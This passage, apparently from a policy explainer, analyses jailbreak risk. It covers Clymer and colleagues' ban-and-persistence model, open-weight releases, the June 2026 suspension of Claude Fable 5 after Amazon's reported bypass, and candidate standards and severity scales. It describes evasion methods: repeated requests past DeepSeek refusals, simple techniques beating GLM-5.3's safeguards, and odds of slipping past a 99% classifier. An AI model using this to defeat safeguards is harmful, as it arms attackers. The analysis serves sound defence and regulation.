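$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are the chances that a project succeeds after $t$ days without and with safeguards. If people make $a$ attempts a year, each success does damage $D$, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long people are willing to persist, the yearly risk is

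$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

Suppose 20 people a year attempt a project that takes 90 requests at three a day. Only those who finish can succeed, and each has a 10% chance. If 40% would persist for the 30 days the project takes with an unguarded model, an average of 0.8 projects a year succeed. If safeguards add 60 days and only 5% would persist for all 90, the average falls to 0.1. If 0.05 projects a year would have succeeded without AI, the safeguards reduce the assistant's contribution from 0.75 to 0.05 successes a year.

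$E(r)$ depends partly on whether an attacker gets an answer before being banned. If an attacker is banned 20 times per answer and takes two days to replace each account, getting 90 answers through separate searches would take almost ten years. A universal jailbreak that works half the time would cut this to about 44 days. The safety case therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer learns of a universal jailbreak and responds.

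Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that keeps red-teaming after release, pays for jailbreaks, buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice, and retrains its filters every 24 hours. The developer also promises to bring the risk back down within a month if its estimates approach the threshold, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak to test whether a month is fast enough. With their example numbers, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices already at work still needed time to finish.

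That margin disappears if a few answers are enough to do serious harm, and Clymer and colleagues do not solve such cases. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt such a project or how long they would persist, and in the example above, guesses about these numbers affect the result as much as the red team's measurements do. The template also leaves out skilled groups with thousands of accounts. It may be most useful for showing a developer which assumption their argument depends on most.

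### When the weights are public

For an open-weight model on a private machine, $q$ is zero. The chance of success before a ban is then 100% for any $p$ above zero, and the attacker is limited only by computation. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

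Providers of closed models can monitor use, ban users, update filters and withdraw a model. AISI notes that developers lose these options permanently when they release the weights. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still filter its own service, but its users can move to another host or run the model themselves. Users can also keep running the old version after the developer publishes a safer one.

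Developers of open-weight models can control access before release. In August 2026, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By late September, the model was available with open weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result is consistent with the difference in access, since part of Claude's protection comes from filters that Anthropic runs on its own servers.

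Strong safeguards on a closed model restrict access to a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it too. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use the time before open-weight models catch up to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

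## Whether a deployed model can be required to have no jailbreaks

Bans, filters and quick repairs make jailbreaks rarer and harder to carry out, but none of them guarantees that a model has no jailbreaks. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of one reported bypass. Whether the restriction was reasonable depends on what standard a deployed model should meet and whether anyone could show that a model meets it.

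### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic says Mythos finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

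On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic said that the researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and that, in one case, Fable had written code showing how to exploit one.

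Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave it 90 minutes to do so and provided no details of the threat. That evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

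Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, working closely with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

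### The dispute over the bypass

The administration based its case on how capable the underlying model was. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Another official told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level, and that any that did would have to go through the government first.

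This argument has some force, because a demonstration shows only the minimum a technique can do, and officials could not know on June 12 how much more this one might do. Nolan also mentions a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it.

WIRED reported on June 17 that officials wanted safeguards that were impossible to circumvent. Sacks described something much narrower, the repair of one bypass. The government got less than officials reportedly wanted, because it lifted the controls with a classifier in place that still misses the technique up to 1% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried the technique 100 times would have up to a 63% chance of getting past the classifier at least once, though Anthropic says any information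 this might reveal is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed nothing unusual. The company found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. In its June 12 statement, quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), the company argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry. But it also said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

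Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion. Its description of the Amazon findings as routine defensive work fits most of the Amazon report, but not the exploit code. The list of cyber uses that Anthropic published after the model's return puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable's classifiers should block. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find is in a low-risk category. The better argument is that an attacker could have got the same code from Haiku. The repair relies on this reasoning too, since Fable now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities.

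Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. MLCommons argues more generally that developers can make jailbreaks less frequent and less harmful but cannot prevent them completely.

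### What each standard would require

A government could forbid all jailbreaks, forbid universal jailbreaks that cost less than a set amount to find, or limit the harm that jailbreaks are likely to cause. The Amazon finding would count differently under each rule.

| Standard | Evidence of failure | Evidence of success | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreaks | One that works | No finite test is enough | Failure |
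| No universal jailbreak below a set cost | One found for less | Many independent searches that fail at that cost | No failure, if the technique was narrow |
| A limit on expected harm | An estimate above the limit | Attack tests combined with data on attackers and their other tools | Probably no failure, if weaker models gave the same help |

### No jailbreaks at all

Testing can find jailbreaks in a model, but it cannot prove that there are none. No matter how many attempts fail, the test only rules out success rates above some small limit for similar attempts, and an attacker can invent a new kind.

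Testing cannot show that a deployed system has no jailbreaks, but a mathematical proof could in principle. The proof is easy for a sufficiently limited service. For example, a service that returns only answers from an approved list cannot give a harmful answer that is not on the list. Nobody has a comparable proof for a general model that writes new text in response to anything a user types, and nobody has proved that every such system must fail. Wolf and colleagues' theorem that jailbreak prompts always exist depends on disputed assumptions and concerns the model without its filters. Anthropic's statement that full robustness is "probably impossible" is therefore a judgement from experience. The UK AI Security Institute's record of finding universal jailbreaks supports that judgement, and a ban on all jailbreaks would also cover narrow ones.

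The rule would also discourage caution. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Each additional kind of request a provider blocks gives users another restriction to bypass. If every bypass counted as a failure, a provider could reduce its failures by blocking only what is clearly dangerous, which would let more borderline requests through.

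A government might still choose this standard for a model so dangerous that a single misuse would be intolerable. In practice, that would mean keeping the model from the public, much as Anthropic did with Mythos. Restricting access would reduce the risk but not remove it, because trusted users can also misuse a model or have their passwords stolen.

### No cheap universal jailbreak

A standard can accept that jailbreaks exist and be based on how much work they take. The *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, which FAR.AI published in July 2026 with its leaderboard, comes closest to this so far. Timm and colleagues require that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the types they list can reliably make a model give practical help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. A developer can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several competitors already use, such as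 separate filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of the model's reasoning. The researchers argue that full safety cases are difficult, and that asking every company to adopt known defences against known attacks is much simpler.

They say that passing doesn't prove a model secure, because the first version of their test leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. It also doesn't set a minimum for the resources a successful attack must require. Failing is more informative, because it shows that familiar methods work with few resources.

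Claude Fable 5 did better than Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's tests, but FAR.AI ran them after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so they can't show how Fable would have done in June. They do show how much a rule about safeguards can differ from one about capability. The models with weaker safeguards stayed available, and the official told Axios that the government did not regard models other than Mythos as national security threats.

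To turn this into a cost standard, a regulator would have to choose an amount, say $100,000, and hire people to spend it. One failed attempt would prove little. Suppose that each of $n$ equally skilled teams has an independent chance $f$ of finding a universal jailbreak within the budget. If all of them fail, the regulator can be 95% confident only that

$$f \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With ten teams, $f$ could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that upper bound below 5% would take 59 teams and $5.9 million, and a single extra success would mean the model didn't meet the standard. The regulator could save money by using automated attacks, but a pass would then be weaker evidence that the model can resist human experts.

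The result would also go out of date as attacking models improve and people publish jailbreaks. A cost standard therefore needs repeated tests and a deadline for repairs. It also doesn't cover narrow jailbreaks, even though a single answer can do great damage if it reveals an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use.

### A limit on expected harm

A limit on expected harm would count narrow and universal jailbreaks according to what people could do with them. A simpler version of Clymer and colleagues' formula gives the harm that one jailbreak adds in a year:

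$$R = n\,(p_1 - p_0)\,D$$

where $n$ is the number of people who use it in an attack, $p_1$ is their chance of success with it, $p_0$ is their chance with the other tools available, and $D$ is the damage from a success.

The disagreement over Fable was largely about $p_1 - p_0$, the amount by which the jailbreak raises an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that 200 attackers would use the jailbreak, each success does $1 million of damage, and each attacker has a 5% chance of success with other tools. If weaker models are nearly as helpful, the jailbreak might raise this chance to 5.1%, which adds $200,000 of expected harm. If the same technique can be extended to Fable's strongest abilities and raises the chance to 15%, it adds $20 million. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports the lower estimate for the outputs that Amazon reported, but the government was worried about outputs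 that nobody had yet seen.

Red-teamers can measure part of $p_1$, and tests of competing models can help estimate $p_0$. The number of attackers and the damage they would do are much harder to estimate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes breaking such judgements down into quantities that can be tracked, and works through phishing as an example, but it deliberately does not name a single threshold. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks also sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, as well as genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

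Without agreed numbers, a harm limit gives a company room to argue that its own model is safe enough. It can also permit a gradual increase in risk if $p_0$ rises with every release. If each of ten successive models gives attackers 10% more help than they had before, the tenth gives them about 2.6 times as much as they had at the start, although each model adds little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses this problem as "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A regulator could avoid it by measuring every model against the tools available on a fixed date, but would eventually block help that anyone can get elsewhere.

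### Grading jailbreaks by severity

The severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets points on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
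- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The points are added, although harm is a product of several factors. This is reasonable if each point stands for a multiplication of the underlying risk, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other criteria show, just as $R$ is zero when $p_1 = p_0$. Reviewers can raise the final level, for instance when no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it.

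If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak provided no capability gain and would rate CJS-0. That result favors Anthropic, which drafted the scale, so the rating would need an outside check. The rating could also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would rate CJS-0.

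An older scale, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, treats other models in almost the opposite way. It gives a jailbreak up to ten points, four of them for the share of vendors and models on which it works. A technique that works on one vendor in five and one model in ten gets 0.65 of those four points. Anthropic told officials that the Amazon result was possible with other models, which lowers its severity on Anthropic's scale but could raise it on 0DIN's. Both approaches make sense, because 0DIN ranks techniques by how widely they threaten the industry, whereas Anthropic's scale measures how much one model adds to an attacker's options, which matters more when deciding whether to withdraw that model.

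In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It therefore closely resembles Anthropic's draft.

### Who decides

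The response to each severity grade has to be decided separately. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid. A government would also have to set the severity level at which it can order a model withdrawn and decide who assigns the grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers now often contest the severity of a finding and set their own timetable for repairs. In June, the government made its own assessment and gave the company hours to respond.

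The White House took a step towards a regular process in August, when it finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Such tests can identify models that need strong safeguards, but a model's hacking ability doesn't show how well its safeguards resist attack. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House chose not to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check what it requires.

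Anthropic has separately promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. A dispute like the one over Fable could then happen before launch, when a delay would not cut off existing users. In June, advance notice alone was not enough to make that happen. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.
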